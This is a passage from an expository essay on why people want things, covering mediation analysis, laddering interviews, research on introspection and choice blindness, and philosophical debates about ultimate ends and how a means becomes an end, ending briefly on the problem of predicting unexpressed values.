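In a mediation analysis, researchers try to show how a treatment works by measuring something between the treatment and the result. If a video changes a belief, and people with that belief are more likely to support the tax, researchers often conclude that the video increased support by changing the belief. In a related comparison, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues used the correlations between beliefs and support to predict how much each video should increase support, given how much it had changed beliefs. The predictions were close to the measured effects for all the policies, though the gap was larger for the carbon tax. The researchers caution that the exact mechanisms are difficult to identify.

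An example with invented numbers shows why caution is necessary. Suppose 30% of people would believe that a carbon tax helps the poor, and would support it, whether or not they saw a video. Another 20% would do both only if they saw the video, and the remaining 50% would do neither, with or without the video. Support is then 30% without the video and 50% with it. In both groups, everyone who has the belief supports the tax and nobody else does. Once we know what someone believes, knowing whether she saw the video does not help us predict her support. A mediation analysis would therefore attribute the whole 20-point increase to the belief.

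But the belief might have had no effect. The 20% could be the people who paid attention, learned about the payments, and also warmed to the presenter, who made the tax seem like something sensible people support. The 30% could be followers of a party that favours the tax and says it helps the poor. The numbers would be the same. The researcher randomized who saw the video but not who acquired the belief, so the link between the belief and support is still only a correlation.

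John Bullock, Donald Green and Shang Ha discuss this problem in *Yes, But What's the Mechanism?* (2010), and also point out that a treatment can affect people differently. Suppose everyone who cares about the poor already believes that the tax would help them, and the video convinces only people who do not care. One experiment could show that the video changes the belief. Another, which persuaded people who care about the poor that the tax would hurt the poor, could show that the belief affects support. Both findings would be correct, but the video would not increase anyone's support by changing this belief.

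The same objection applies to Cialdini's argument about oneness, since he measured people's sense of oneness but did not vary it independently of their empathy. It also applies to the correlations in Vázquez-Millán's study. Students who misunderstood the instructions might have rated the devalued reward highly and kept pressing, but some students might also have been careless in both their ratings and their pressing.

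Researchers can get closer to an answer by changing the belief a second time. After the video, they could tell some people that the figures for payments to poor families were wrong. Those who supported the tax for the sake of the poor should lose interest in it, while those who supported it because they came to like the presenter should not. Since any correction might make the presenter seem less reliable, another group should hear that the video was wrong about something else, such as the number of jobs that green infrastructure would create. This group would be a control, like the rats that fell ill after eating the free food.

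## Asking people why they want things

Experiments that change what people want or believe are slow and expensive, and each can test only a few possible reasons. Asking people why they want something is much easier. Hume imagined asking a man why he exercised and then why he wanted to be healthy, and market researchers have asked almost the same questions since the late 1970s. Their interviews produce detailed chains of means and ends. But people can be mistaken about why they want things, and a sincere answer may be a reason they thought of afterwards.

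### Laddering

The marketing researcher Jonathan Gutman set out means-end chain theory in 1982. It holds that people choose products for their attributes, want the attributes for their consequences, and want the consequences for the sake of a few personal values, such as belonging or self-esteem. *Laddering Theory, Method, Analysis, and Interpretation* (Reynolds and Gutman, 1988) explains laddering, an interview method for finding these chains. The interviewer asks someone to compare several products and say which differences she cares about, then asks "Why is that important to you?" and turns each answer into the next question.

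One woman in a study of salty snacks said she wanted flavoured chips because they had a strong taste, which made her eat less. Eating less kept her from getting fat, which gave her a better figure and helped her self-esteem. The researchers coded the flavouring and the taste as attributes, the next three answers as consequences, and self-esteem as a value. If her account is correct, she should lose interest in flavoured chips on learning that strong tastes make people eat more.

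Some steps in a ladder are not means-end beliefs. Another person told the interviewer that the carbonation in a wine cooler (a bottled drink made with wine) had no benefit, and that they had no particular reason for liking it. When the interviewer stayed silent, the respondent added that carbonation made the drink crisp, refreshing and thirst-quenching, especially after mowing the lawn, and that it was like a reward for finishing a chore. The researchers put "completing a chore (accomplishment)" at the top of this ladder. But the respondent had the drink after mowing the lawn, so it was hardly a means to finishing the chore.

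Silence is one of several techniques interviewers use when respondents run out of answers. It may give respondents time to remember their reasons, or it may push them to invent some. Another technique is to ask about other people. One respondent drank wine coolers at friends' parties "just because they have them". The interviewer asked why the friends had them, and the respondent guessed that they wanted to impress their guests, probably for their own self-esteem. The resulting ladder ends in self-esteem, but it describes the respondent's theory about the friends, and the respondent's first answer may have fully explained why he or she drank the wine coolers.

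### From ladders to a map

Researchers usually combine the ladders into a map. They give similar answers the same code, count how often each answer leads to each of the others, and draw the links that reach a minimum count, usually between three and five mentions with 50 or 60 people. Links that meet end to end form chains.

Suppose two people like strong-tasting snacks because they eat less of them and so save money. Two others like small bags because they eat less and so keep their figures. If two mentions are enough for a link, the map connects both strong taste and small bags to eating less, and eating less to both saving money and keeping one's figure. A reader can trace four chains, but the respondents gave only two. A company that advertised its strong-tasting snack as slimming would appeal to a reason that none of the four gave for liking strong taste.

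Reynolds and Gutman acknowledge that a chain can appear in the map even if no one person gave it. They recommend also counting how many people who mentioned the first item in a chain eventually reached the last. In the snack example, nobody who mentioned strong taste went on to mention a better figure, so the count would be zero. Their own map, based on hypothetical data from 67 people, also has a path from a drink's crispness to self-esteem, although no respondent's ladder includes both.

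This resembles the mistake of treating a correlation across people as a fact about each of them. It is easier to avoid here because the researchers start with each person's own chain and can keep it.

It is harder to tell whether the individual ladders are accurate, and researchers have done surprisingly little to find out. In *A hard look at hard laddering*, Phillips and Reynolds (2009) called for more work to validate both the original interviews ("soft" laddering) and the more structured "hard" version. In *Registered Report*, Manolios, Jonker and Liem (2023) planned to survey 600 people to check links between music and personal values from earlier interviews. Half would rate direct links from musical features to values, and the other half would rate links that went through consequences. A 1994 review had claimed that this middle step was necessary, but Manolios and colleagues could not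 find the study behind the claim.

Their survey asks about other people's tastes, so it could show that many people believe loud music serves a certain value, but not that anybody likes loud music for that reason.

Reynolds and Gutman also had doubts about what people can report. They described research that compared people's preferences among brands with the considerations in their ladders. People were not particularly good at recognising which considerations best distinguished the brands for them. Reynolds and Gutman concluded that researchers should be suspicious of the self-ratings used in many consumer surveys. They did not extend this suspicion to laddering, although laddering also depends on what people say about themselves.

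### Mistakes about one's own reasons

The best-known evidence that people misreport their reasons comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In one study, 52 passers-by in a shop judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice, and when the researchers asked whether it could have had an effect, virtually everyone said no.

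Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their choices by judging what would plausibly cause such a choice, much as a stranger would, rather than by observing the actual causes. The best evidence for this is an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, in which women read a long file about someone applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five facts, including whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had excellent academic results, and whether she had spilled coffee during her interview. The readers rated her on four qualities, then said how much each fact had influenced each rating. Because different readers saw different versions of the file, the researchers could calculate how much each fact had actually influenced the ratings.

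| Rating | Correlation between reported and actual influence |
|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 |
| How much the reader liked her | −0.31 |

Each correlation compares only five facts, so the exact figures mean little, but the contrast is large. Nisbett and Bellows also briefly described the facts to people who never saw the file, and asked how each fact would affect their ratings. These people gave nearly the same answers as the readers and were about as accurate. The readers were probably right about intelligence because everyone knows good academic results suggest it.

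If Miriam says she wants the vaccination to avoid flu, she too is giving the answer a stranger would guess, and she could give it even if she really wanted the bonus. But their agreement does not show that she is guessing, because she may know her reason while the stranger only infers it. People with unusual reasons provide a better test. If Miriam correctly said that a charming nurse in a television drama had inspired her, general knowledge about vaccination could not explain her accuracy.

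Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge the limits of their studies. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though they were also bad at predicting which influences would matter. Position may have been only one influence on which stockings people chose, so people may have been right that something else mattered more. Some may have denied the effect to avoid looking silly.

The stocking study also has a limitation that matters more for instrumental desires. Being on the right of a table can cause shoppers to choose a pair of stockings, but it is nobody's reason for wanting stockings. A shopper could know that she wanted stockings in order to look smart at work and have no idea why she picked that pair. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know more than observers do about their own feelings, plans and intentions, but they deny that people can observe the process that leads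 from these to a judgment or a choice. On their view, Miriam may know that she minds flu and believes in the vaccine, but she is less reliable about whether this is why she wants it.

### Defending a position one did not take

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) complained in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* that nobody was running a research programme to continue the work of Nisbett and Wilson's article, though it was perhaps the most cited in recent research on consciousness. In their own method, choice blindness, experimenters secretly change the outcome of a person's choice and then ask her to explain it. In the first experiment (Johansson and others, 2005), people chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenters sometimes showed them the rejected face as if it were the one they had chosen, and asked why they had chosen it. Many people did not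 seem to notice the switch and gave reasons for choosing that face.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, applied the method to moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 statements from 1 to 9. Roughly half saw general principles, and the rest saw current issues. The statements that the researchers planned to change were on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page. When participants turned the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and exposed statements with the opposite meaning. The researchers then asked participants to turn back to the first page, read some of their answers aloud and explain them. For example, someone who had strongly agreed that the government should be forbidden from monitoring e-mail on a large scale to combat crime and terrorism now seemed to have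 strongly agreed that it should be permitted.

Each participant discussed two reversed statements. Excluding neutral answers, which the reversal did not affect, participants corrected 47% of the reversals (44% for principles and 50% for current issues), either immediately or when the researchers questioned them afterwards. 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had first said.

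The participants had not simply been indifferent. Unnoticed reversals moved a person's opinion by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. People were more likely to notice a reversal when they had a stronger opinion about the statement, but even when they had chosen 1 or 9, they missed almost a third of the reversals. Those who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing than others.

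If a person wanted to forbid surveillance a few minutes ago and now gives reasons for permitting it, those reasons cannot explain her earlier answer. The fluency and confidence of an explanation are therefore poor evidence that it is correct. But she need not have invented everything she said. She may want both privacy and safety, and believe that surveillance would reduce privacy and increase safety. She could then argue sincerely for either side using ends and means-end beliefs she already had. Her mistake would be about whether privacy or safety had mattered more to her when she first answered.

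Later studies suggest that people notice more than they report. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, ran three experiments that varied how competent the experimenter seemed. Participants were more likely to report a mismatch when the experimenter seemed unreliable. Some participants in other studies may therefore have stayed silent because they trusted the experimenter more than their own memory. Hall and colleagues had tried to make corrections easy, and told participants that they would not judge anyone's opinions. They also say that participants seemed genuinely surprised when they learned about the trick, but a person who assumed she had misread the form could be surprised too.

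*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence from pupil measurements and behaviour that people detect some swaps without saying so. An earlier study, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, also reports unconscious detection. Vogel writes in a Lund University thesis that very little is known about what happens in people's minds when they notice a change or fail to. If people do register the change, their original attitudes are probably more stable than the early studies suggested, though they can still explain a choice they did not make.

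### When the attitude comes before the reason

People can also get an explanation backwards. Nisbett and Wilson showed students an interview with a college teacher who spoke with a European accent. In one version he was warm and enthusiastic, and in the other he was rigid and distrustful. His appearance, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both, but most students who saw the cold version found them irritating. These students said that disliking his accent, appearance and mannerisms had made them like him less, when in fact disliking him had made them like those features less.

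Something similar can happen with means-end beliefs. A person may favour a policy for one reason, then come to believe that it has good effects and offer those effects as her reason. This rationalisation need not be a lie, because she may sincerely hold the belief and think that it explains her attitude.

People often defend the death penalty as a means of deterring murder, which makes it a natural case to study. Phoebe Ellsworth and Lee Ross surveyed 500 residents of Northern California for *Public Opinion and Capital Punishment* (1983). Respondents generally knew little about the facts of capital punishment, and said that their attitudes would not change if their beliefs about deterrence were wrong. They also tended to endorse every reason on their own side. Ellsworth and Ross concluded that the attitudes did not come from reasoned beliefs. If people had worked out their attitudes from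 the likely effects, we would expect more of them to see some drawbacks to their own position, as Miriam does when she expects a sore arm.

Brittany Liu and Peter Ditto tested the reverse influence in *What Dilemma? Moral Evaluation Shapes Factual Belief* (2013). They first found that the more people thought an act was wrong in itself, the less good and the more harm they expected it to do. This was true of artificial dilemmas and of real issues such as capital punishment. They then gave people essays arguing that capital punishment was right or wrong in itself. The essays contained no information about its harms or benefits, but they changed what people believed about both.

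A survey cannot easily distinguish rationalisation from an instrumental desire. Suppose that 100 people all want fewer murders. Of the 50 who think the death penalty deters murder, 40 support it. Of the 50 who do not, 10 support it. The correlation between the belief and support is 0.6. This result could arise if half of the people read that executions deter murder, and most of them came to support executions for that reason. It could also arise if half already thought that murderers deserved to die, and most of them then came to believe that executions deter murder. In both cases, supporters might say they favoured the death penalty because it prevents murder.

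Asking how much each person cares about preventing murder may not help. If support depends on a belief about deterrence, the belief should matter more to people who care more about preventing murder. But people looking for a justification are also likely to choose one that appeals to something they care about.

Ellsworth and Ross's follow-up question, whether people would still support the death penalty if it did not deter murder, is more useful. A supporter who says yes has at least one other reason, or no reason of this kind. Deterrence may still be one of her reasons, so the interviewer should also ask whether she would support the policy less strongly. It would also help to ask whether she would support it if it deterred murder but murderers did not deserve to die.

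The answers are still self-reports and may be wrong. In several of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, people who predicted how something would affect them made the same mistakes as people who had experienced it. Someone who wants to sound principled may say that evidence would never change her mind, and someone who wants to sound reasonable may say that it certainly would. The surest way to tell the two explanations apart is to change the belief and the attitude separately.

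| Change | If she supports the policy because she thinks it deters | If she believes it deters because she supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Good evidence convinces her that it does not deter | Her support falls | Her support stays the same, and she may offer a new reason |
| A moral argument that does not mention deterrence changes her attitude | Her belief about deterrence stays the same | Her belief about deterrence changes to match |

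The first change is one of the three experimental tests of Miriam's desire. The second is close to what Liu and Ditto did with their essays. Their result shows that attitudes can affect beliefs about consequences, but it doesn't rule out the reverse. Both could happen in the same person. Someone might come to believe that the death penalty deters crime because she supports it, and that belief might become one of her real reasons for supporting it once she begins to doubt that anybody deserves to die.

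### When people know their reasons

None of this shows that people are usually wrong. In Nisbett and Wilson's example, a stranger hits someone for no reason, and the victim can correctly explain why he dislikes the stranger. They expect people to be accurate when the real influence is easy to notice and a plausible cause, with few other plausible candidates. They attribute this accuracy to good general theories rather than introspection. Other psychologists have been more optimistic. Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, treats Nisbett and Wilson's dispute with Ericsson and Simon, who defended verbal reports, as typical of how polarised opinion on introspection had become.

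Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found that people can know a good deal about how they choose. In two studies, participants made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes that differed in nine features, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers used statistical models to estimate the weights from the choices. The average correlation between a participant's reported and estimated weights was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in the other. In a third study, about films, it was 0.57.

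About half of the participants in the housing studies had used only one feature, which made their choices easy to describe. Excluding these participants, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. People were worse at describing how they had combined the features. Only about 35% correctly identified which of three shortcuts they had used, though guessing would have been right about 17% of the time.

Morris and colleagues also repeated Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders. They showed each observer all the choices one participant had made, and paid the observer for judging the weights accurately. The observers did fairly well, but the people who had made the choices did better, with average correlations 0.17 higher for homes and 0.25 higher for films. This advantage suggests that people were not relying only on general theories or watching their own behaviour. It could come from introspection,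 although Morris and colleagues say they cannot completely rule out other private knowledge, such as memories of past choices.

The conditions were favourable, since participants knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose, the features were set out in a table, and the questions came straight after the choices. Farber (2026) found a much less encouraging result with food. In that study, 471 people each made 27 choices between foods that differed in nine attributes, and also ranked those attributes by importance. The top-ranked attribute matched the one that mattered most in their choices for only 12.9% of people, while random guessing would have been right about 11% of the time. However, it is hard to estimate what mattered most to each person from so few choices, so some of the mismatches may be estimation errors.

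These studies cover only the lowest part of a ladder. Someone who correctly says that kitchen quality mattered to her has not said why she wants a good kitchen. She may know why, especially if she is a keen cook and thought about it while choosing. But the higher answers in a ladder often concern things people have seldom considered, such as how a snack contributes to their self-esteem, and the interviewer has no choices to compare them with. Researchers could check such answers with an experiment after the interview. For example, they could show good evidence that strong tastes make people eat more to the woman who ate flavoured chips to keep her figure, and then offer her flavoured or plain chips. If she still took the flavoured ones, she might simply like the taste.

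## Where the chain of reasons ends, and when a means becomes an end

When interviewers asked the woman who bought flavoured chips why things mattered to her, her last answer was self-esteem. The last answer of the man Hume imagined was pain. People may stop answering because they are tired of the questions or don't know what to say. But according to an old argument, the answers must end somewhere, because nobody could want everything only as a means to something else.

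### The regress argument

Suppose someone wants one thing only as a means to a second, the second only as a means to a third, and so on. The series could continue forever, return to where it began, or end in something they want at least partly for its own sake. An endless series seems impossible, because a finite mind cannot hold infinitely many desires. A circle is easier to imagine, but if someone wanted money only for the sake of power, and power only for the sake of money, this would not explain why they wanted either.

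The repaired formula for the value of a means gives the same result. Suppose money would raise his chance of power by 0.5, power would raise his chance of money by 0.5, and he wants neither for its own sake. Then D(money) = 0.5 × D(power) and D(power) = 0.5 × D(money). Substituting the second equation into the first gives D(money) = 0.25 × D(money), so D(money) must be 0. If he thought that each guaranteed the other, any number would satisfy the equations, but nothing he wanted or believed would determine which number was right.

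The argument shows that each chain ends somewhere, but not that all chains end in the same place, just as every street in a town can have an end without all of them leading to one square. It also does not show that ultimate ends are fixed, because it is about what a person wants at one time, and she may have different ends next year.

It also doesn't show that ultimate ends lack support. Someone who wants her friends to be happy for their own sake has no further end to mention, but her desire has causes, and she may have plenty to say about why their happiness is good. *Two Conceptions of Instrumental Thought* makes the stronger claim that people can work out means to their final ends only if they conceive of those ends as good in themselves.

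### One ultimate end or many

Psychological hedonists believe that every chain of reasons ends in a desire for pleasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that this desire is innate and is the only intrinsic desire people have. Other philosophers think people want many things for their own sake, including the welfare of their children and the success of their sports teams. These philosophers have more to explain. If Ben wants the Columbus Blue Jackets to win for its own sake, he was certainly not born wanting this, so they must explain how he came to want it. A hedonist can say that Ben was born wanting pleasure and learned that ice hockey provides it.

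John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), argues that people desire nothing except happiness. He regards this as a question of fact that people can settle by observing themselves and others. He expects them to find that desiring something and finding the idea of it pleasant are the same thing.

Even if he is right about this, it doesn't follow that pleasure is what people want. Ben may find it pleasant to think about his team winning, but he is thinking about the win, not about his own pleasure. Some philosophers hold that pleasure usually results from getting what we want. If so, Ben enjoys the win because he already wanted it, so his enjoyment can't explain why he wanted it.

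Suppose a father could choose between two futures. In one, his daughter does well but he never hears about it. In the other, she does badly but he is convinced she is doing well. If he wanted only pleasure, and would forget having chosen, he should prefer the second. Many parents would say they prefer the first. A hedonist could reply that they are avoiding the pain of choosing the second, much as defenders of egoism proposed new selfish ends in response to Batson's experiments.

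### From means to end

Mill accepts that people come to want some things for their own sake that they first wanted as means. His main example is money, which people originally want only for what it will buy. They associate it so strongly with everything else they want that some come to want money itself. As evidence, he says that the desire to possess money is often stronger than the desire to use it, and can keep growing as the desires for what it would buy fade. He gives a similar account of power, fame and virtue.

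Mill tries to reconcile the miser's love of money with hedonism by saying that money has become part of the miser's happiness. G. E. Moore objected in the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903) that Mill contradicts himself. Mill defines happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain. If owning money is only a source of pleasure, the miser still wants it as a means. If money itself is part of what he ultimately wants, he wants something other than pleasure. The objection is good, but Mill's account of how people come to love money does not depend on his hedonism.

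Mill distinguishes a means becoming an end from habit. People may keep doing something out of habit when they no longer want it for itself, or may want it only because it has become their settled purpose. So a man who saves automatically, like a rat that has pressed a lever hundreds of times, may not love money.

In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, the American psychologist Gordon Allport (1937) turned the idea into a general principle. He argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them, as a tree no longer depends on its seed. For example, a man who went to sea to earn a living may still long for the sea after becoming a wealthy banker. A student who chose a subject because the class met at a convenient hour may become absorbed in it for life. Allport opposed theories, such as Freud's, that trace adult motives back to a few instincts.

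Allport also cites experiments in which behaviour outlasted its original cause. Rats that had learned a habit when hungry often performed it after eating their fill. Workers who had sped up for special incentives kept up the pace when the incentives ended. In a study by Olson, rats scratched their ears after he put an irritating substance on them, and were still scratching unusually often a month later, when their ears had healed. But habit could explain all of these results. The banker and the student are closer to what Allport needs, which is a case where a means has become an end, but they are illustrations, and he does not rule out that they have other ends. The banker may miss the company of a crew, or just want to get away from the bank.

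The psychologist William McDougall had objected to an earlier version of the principle. If practice turns a means into an end, he argued, people should become keener on walking and dressing as they get better at them. Allport replied that only skills a person hasn't yet mastered become ends. A child who is learning to dress wants to do it for its own sake, but loses interest once it is easy. Art, science and craftsmanship can hold someone's interest for life because nobody ever perfects them. This reply works well for the student, and perhaps for the miser, whose fortune could always be larger. It works less well for another of Allport's examples, a city-dweller who longs for his native hills, since he isn't trying to complete anything.

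The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a mechanism, proposed by Timothy Schroeder in 2004, by which a means can become an end. A baby has intrinsic desires for a full stomach and a dry bottom. If it realises that its mother helps with these, it will want her presence as a means to them. But if her presence often comes just before it gets what it wants, reward-based learning will also tend to give it an intrinsic desire for her presence, whether or not it realises that she helps. Schroeder also holds that to desire something just is to use representations of it to drive this kind of learning. The mechanism doesn't depend on this definition, which is hard to accept because it implies that a creature could want sunny days without feeling anything about them or being inclined to do anything about them.

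The mechanism does not require the new object of desire to have been a means. The sound of footsteps in the hall might also become an object of desire if it regularly came before a feed. It is also unclear why the new desire should last. Allport notes that a dog stops salivating at a bell if food never comes with it again. He adds that a single association with an accident or a bereavement can affect someone for life, but he doesn't explain why only some associations last.

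### Whether the old desire has survived

Cox says that nobody has observed a fully rational person still wanting something *merely* as a means after the end is gone. Allport's banker isn't a clear counterexample, because he may now love the sea for itself. But Cox could say this about any desire that survived, so we need evidence that the banker has an intrinsic desire, other than the fact that he still wants to go to sea.

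Some of the evidence would have to come from before he was rich. Suppose someone had offered him the same wage for a job ashore. If he had still preferred the sea, he already wanted it for some other reason, and it would be no surprise that his desire survived. But suppose he would happily have taken the job ashore, and then he inherited a fortune the next day and still wanted to go to sea. A new intrinsic desire would have had little time to develop, so his desire would be a much better candidate for an instrumental desire that had outlasted its end. His later behaviour would also help to distinguish the possibilities.

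| Why he still goes to sea | What we would expect |
|---|---|
| He wants to be at sea for its own sake | He goes without pay, looks for new ways to go, and still wants to after thinking it over |
| He has a new end, such as company | He loses interest if he finds the same company ashore |
| He acts from habit | He heads for the docks without thinking, but does not miss the sea when he is away from it |
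| His old instrumental desire has persisted | He still prefers the ships that pay best, and loses interest when he reflects that he does not need the pay |

Only the last result would count against Cox, and only if the banker knew he was rich and no longer cared about the wage. Mill and Allport report no observations this detailed, so their examples do not refute Cox's claim. But the examples do show that it is risky to predict that someone will stop wanting a means when she no longer has the end it first served. The prediction holds only if she still wants it only as a means, and that may have changed since she first wanted it.

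The causal and constitutive accounts also describe the change differently. On the causal account, the same desire could depend on the wage at first and later sustain itself. On the constitutive account, the love of the sea must be a new state, because the old desire consisted of wanting the wage and believing that sailing would provide it. Allport describes one motive growing out of another, which fits the causal account slightly better, but a new desire could also grow alongside the old one.

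### Rigoli's learned hierarchy

*The psychology of ultimate values* (Rigoli, 2021) presents a mathematical theory of how people acquire their ends. The theory has three levels of what Rigoli calls "values". Basic values are experiences that people are born liking or disliking, such as food, pain, admiration and the sight of someone else in pain. Contextual values are things that lead to good experiences in particular situations. Ultimate values are general goals or rules, such as "do not lie" or "get a PhD", that lead to good experiences across many situations. Rigoli uses "ultimate" to mean independent of context, but he also thinks that once people adopt such a goal, they pursue it as an end in itself, usually without knowing what it was originally based on.

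His main example is an imaginary Alexander the Great choosing between conquest, philosophy and luxury. The table shows how likely each way of life is to be rewarding in each of three places.

| | Battlefield | Palace | Public square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conquest | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Philosophy | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Luxury | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Alexander assumes that he will be rewarded and uses Bayes' rule to work out which way of life is most probable given that assumption. The answer is conquest, which he then pursues everywhere, even in the palace, where luxury would be more rewarding. Rigoli suggests that people evolved to choose this way because it saves them from evaluating every situation from scratch.

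Rigoli gives the probabilities as 0.7 for conquest, 0.1 for philosophy and 0.2 for luxury. But if Alexander has no initial preference and expects to be in each place equally often, the average chances of reward are about 0.73, 0.37 and 0.37, which make the probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Rigoli's figures need different starting assumptions, which he does not state. He also says the sights of the palace would tempt Alexander to switch to luxury. With equal starting probabilities, those sights would raise Alexander's estimate of the chance that he is in the palace from a third to 0.69, but conquest would still be ahead of luxury, by 0.55 to 0.49. Different numbers in the table could produce the results Rigoli wants, so the problem is with the example, not the theory.

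The theory has little direct evidence, and Rigoli reports no new data. He relies mainly on experiments in which animals learn to associate a token with food and then work for the token, even if the work never leads to food. These experiments support the idea that a means can come to motivate behaviour by itself, but they do not show that people choose a general goal by a calculation like Alexander's and then follow it everywhere. Rigoli acknowledges that people may have several ultimate values at once, and that he has not explained in detail how they learn the probabilities.

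The theory also implies that people's goals should change when society changes what is rewarding, but it does not specify how quickly. So it fits both a banker who keeps longing for the sea and one who soon prefers banking.

### Instances, vague ends and respect

So far, the links in the chain have been beliefs that one thing would help bring about another. But someone who wants a good holiday has to decide what would count as one before she can look for ways to have it. Henry Richardson discusses this kind of reasoning in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994), and Sylvan adapts an example from the book in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*. A diner wants something light and vegetarian, sees that the restaurant's only such dish is a salad, thinks it would be rather nice, and decides to have it. Eating the salad would itself be eating something light and vegetarian, rather than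 a cause of doing so.

The diner has made a vague end more specific, and now wants the salad for its own sake. Another diner might have no taste for salad and want it only because it fits her plan to eat lightly. Her desire would be a realizer desire, like the desire to hold back from yelling at the reveller because doing so is civil. If both diners learned that they didn't need to eat lightly, the second would lose interest in the salad, but the first might still want it.

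Realizer desires also require different arithmetic. If being civil tonight is worth 10 to someone, and holding back is how she would be civil, then holding back is worth 10 for that reason. Adding 10 for the restraint to 10 for the civility would count the same thing twice.

Sylvan also describes people who act for the sake of something without trying to bring about more of it. Someone who respects your privacy knocks before entering your room because respecting your privacy involves knocking. Suppose reading one flatmate's diary would let her catch a person who secretly reads everybody's. She may refuse because she respects her flatmate's privacy, even though reading the diary could promote respect for privacy overall. Similarly, someone may treasure a scarf because a friend gave it to her, even if she seldom wears it and does not think that keeping it will help the friendship.

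A defender of the hierarchy can describe the end more precisely. Perhaps the person wants *herself* to respect *this* flatmate's privacy *now*, and leaving the diary alone is an instance of that. Sylvan accepts that we can describe her action this way, but thinks it misrepresents her reasoning. The defender can still say that her wish to knock depends on a further attitude and a belief, since she would stop knocking if told to walk straight in. But such dependence is not always that of a means on an end, and a theory that assumes it is will sometimes predict the wrong choice, as with the diary.

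Sylvan goes further and argues that we can do without the idea of instrumental rationality. The argument depends partly on a narrow sense of "means", in which going to the park only puts someone in a position to fly a kite and is not a means to flying it. In the broader sense, which covers anything that makes an end more likely, going to the park is a means, and so is Miriam's vaccination.

### Revising ends in the light of means

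In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), John Dewey raised a different objection to the hierarchy. He denied that people first settle their ends and then look for means. He illustrated this with Charles Lamb's comic story about the discovery of roast pork, in which a house burns down with pigs inside, the owners find that they like the taste, and people then burn down houses whenever they want pork. Dewey argued that this would not be absurd if the worth of an end did not depend on the means to it. In his view, an end is a provisional plan, which people should revise as they learn what it would take to achieve it.

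The hierarchical theorist can easily answer that the people in the story want somewhere to live as well as pork. If the pork is worth 5 to them and the house 100, burning the house to get the pork is worth −95. They should therefore stop burning houses, but they can still want pork just as much.

Dewey's objection is stronger when pursuing the means changes the end. Suppose a woman wants to be a surgeon, and during her training discovers that she would rather look after patients over many years. In part, she has learned that surgery is not what she imagined. But she may also have come to care about something that had never mattered to her before, and that she could not have worked out from her old ends. The theorist can correctly reply that she had ultimate ends both before and after the change, which is all that the regress argument requires. But the theorist then concedes to Dewey that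 we cannot list someone's ultimate ends once and work out all her later desires from the list and her beliefs, because carrying out her plans may change the list.

Wanting something for its own sake can also make it more useful. In *Educational Values*, a chapter of *Democracy and Education* (1916), Dewey writes that pupils should at some point appreciate arithmetic for its own sake, just as they do poetry. Otherwise, it will be less useful to them when they need it as a tool. A pupil's enjoyment of arithmetic may make it more useful to her without her enjoying it for that usefulness, so this does not make the chain of reasons circular.

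The trainee surgeon could have changed her ends without reasoning about them. Elijah Millgram, in his dissertation *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning* (1991), argues that people can also reason their way to new ends. He describes three ways of doing this:

- Someone may learn more about two things she wants and find that they are incompatible, so that reason requires her to revise her desires.
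- She may pay attention to what she enjoys in order to find out what is worth wanting for its own sake.
- Love or friendship may give her rational grounds for adjusting her ends.

A hierarchical theorist would describe these cases differently. Someone who wants both a quiet life and a career in politics can give up whichever she wants less. Someone who tries opera and enjoys it may only have discovered another means to pleasure. We could test this by offering her something else she would enjoy equally. She should be happy to swap if pleasure is her end, but she may refuse if her enjoyment has shown her that opera is worth wanting. If someone comes to care about birds because her friend does, Schroeder's kind of learning might explain the change without appealing to reasoning.

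It can be hard to tell whether reasoning has produced a new intrinsic desire. According to Michael Smith, someone who believes she would want to give money to poor countries if she were rational will tend to acquire an intrinsic desire to give. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that her desire might instead be a realizer desire, if she already wanted to do whatever is rational and sees giving as an instance of it. The two would probably feel the same. But if she later decided that reason did not require her to give, a realizer desire should disappear, whereas an intrinsic desire could remain.

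Millgram also argues that explaining people by their beliefs and desires expresses the view that all practical reasoning is about means, and that it cannot be an empirical theory. The second claim seems too strong. Such explanations predict that a rat will press a lever less often once it dislikes the food, and that people will want a carbon tax more once they believe it works. These predictions are empirical, because either could have turned out to be false.

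## Predicting unexpressed attitudes, resolving disagreement and serving interests

If we know why Miriam wants the vaccination, we can predict some of her other desires, including ones she has never expressed. We can also judge whether evidence would end a dispute between her and someone who opposes vaccination, and whether getting a vaccination that does not work would do her any good. But all of this requires knowing her ends and beliefs, and her behaviour may be a poor guide to both.

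### A scorpion in the bedroom

People care about many things without ever having a chance to show it. De Font-Reaulx does not want a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had to run away from one, so a machine that learned his desires only from his behaviour would miss this one. He calls the difficulty of predicting such attitudes from a limited sample the "value generalization problem". The problem becomes more serious as machines become more capable. A music service needs to predict only what its customers want to hear, but a machine that could bring about things nobody has ever experienced would also need to predict what people would think of them.

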